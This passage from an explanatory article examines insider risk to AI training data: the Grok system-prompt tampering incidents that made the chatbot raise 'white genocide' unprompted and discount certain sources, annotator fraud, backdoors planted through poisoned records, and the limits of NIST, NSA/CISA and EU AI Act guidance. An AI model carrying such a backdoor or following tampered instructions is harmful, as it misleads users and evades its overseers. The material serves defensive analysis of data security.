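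In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without permission. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. The company blamed another unauthorized change to the prompt and said that whoever made it had bypassed its review process.

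Both xAI incidents involved changes to a system prompt, not to training data. Such changes take effect at once and are easy to reverse, and users noticed both quickly. A backdoor planted through training data would be slower to install and much harder to find. The incidents do show that a person inside an AI company can sometimes change a product used by millions of people without anyone's approval, whereas an annotator's records would change the product only if their effect survived training.

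Direct hiring does not guarantee that a company knows its staff either. Some of the 300 organizations in the Chapman case were employers that believed they had hired the Americans whose identities the workers had stolen. An AI company that hired thousands of remote annotators itself would face the same problem as a vendor, perhaps with less experience handling it. The clearest advantage of employees is that a company can have a small, trusted group write the most sensitive records, such as refusal examples, and recheck a sample of everything else.

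As of December 5, 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a contractor poisoning a deployed AI model. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare or difficult, but a good backdoor would stay hidden. Banerjee, who writes about AI policy, argues that the most successful sabotage of any kind may never become public, because victims dislike admitting that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise. The known cases of fraud and theft came to light because money, accounts or data changed hands, and poisoning need not leave such signs.

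### What guidance and contracts ask of suppliers

Official guidance on data poisoning mostly concerns datasets and computer systems, with much less on the people who write the records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks and distinguishes attackers by what they control, such as the training data, the labels or the model itself. This helps a company describe what a dishonest labeler could do. NIST also sets out defenses, including cleaning the training data and inspecting finished models, and warns that they have limits.

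In *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and their partners advise organizations to record where data came from, restrict who can change it, and use digital signatures to authenticate revisions. They also recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If a vendor calculates a hash when an annotator submits a record and the AI company calculates it again on delivery, any change in between will produce a different code.

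These measures would help against an intruder like the one at Mercor, as long as the intruder couldn't also replace the hashes. They offer no protection against a dishonest annotator, because a false label still has a valid hash and a vendor can sign it in good faith. The agencies also suggest that buyers consider asking suppliers to certify that a dataset contains no known compromised data, but a vendor can honestly certify a dataset that contains a backdoor it doesn't know about.

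The European Union's AI Act is binding, though its most specific rule applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. Article 25 requires written agreements between their providers and many of the providers' suppliers. For the largest general-purpose models, the Act requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity, and providers must document where their training data came from. The Act doesn't specify how a company should check an annotator's identity or how many people should judge each answer.

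AI companies have published little about what they require of vendors. In its system card for Claude 4 (2025), Anthropic commits to working only with data platforms that pay workers fairly and provide safe working conditions, and refers to standards in its contracts. Those terms protect the annotators. Fair pay may also help protect the data, since it gives workers less reason to rent out an account or accept a bribe, but it doesn't replace checking who did the work. Contracts may contain stricter security terms that the companies keep private.

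A vendor's fraud controls would be more useful to its customers if the contract required the vendor to attach an account identifier to each record and report later bans. When Outlier blocks 40 accounts, the AI companies that bought the work can find and remove those accounts' records only if they have this information. A company that has already trained a model on the data may have to retrain it without those records, or at least search the blocked accounts' prompts for a repeated phrase and test the model with it.
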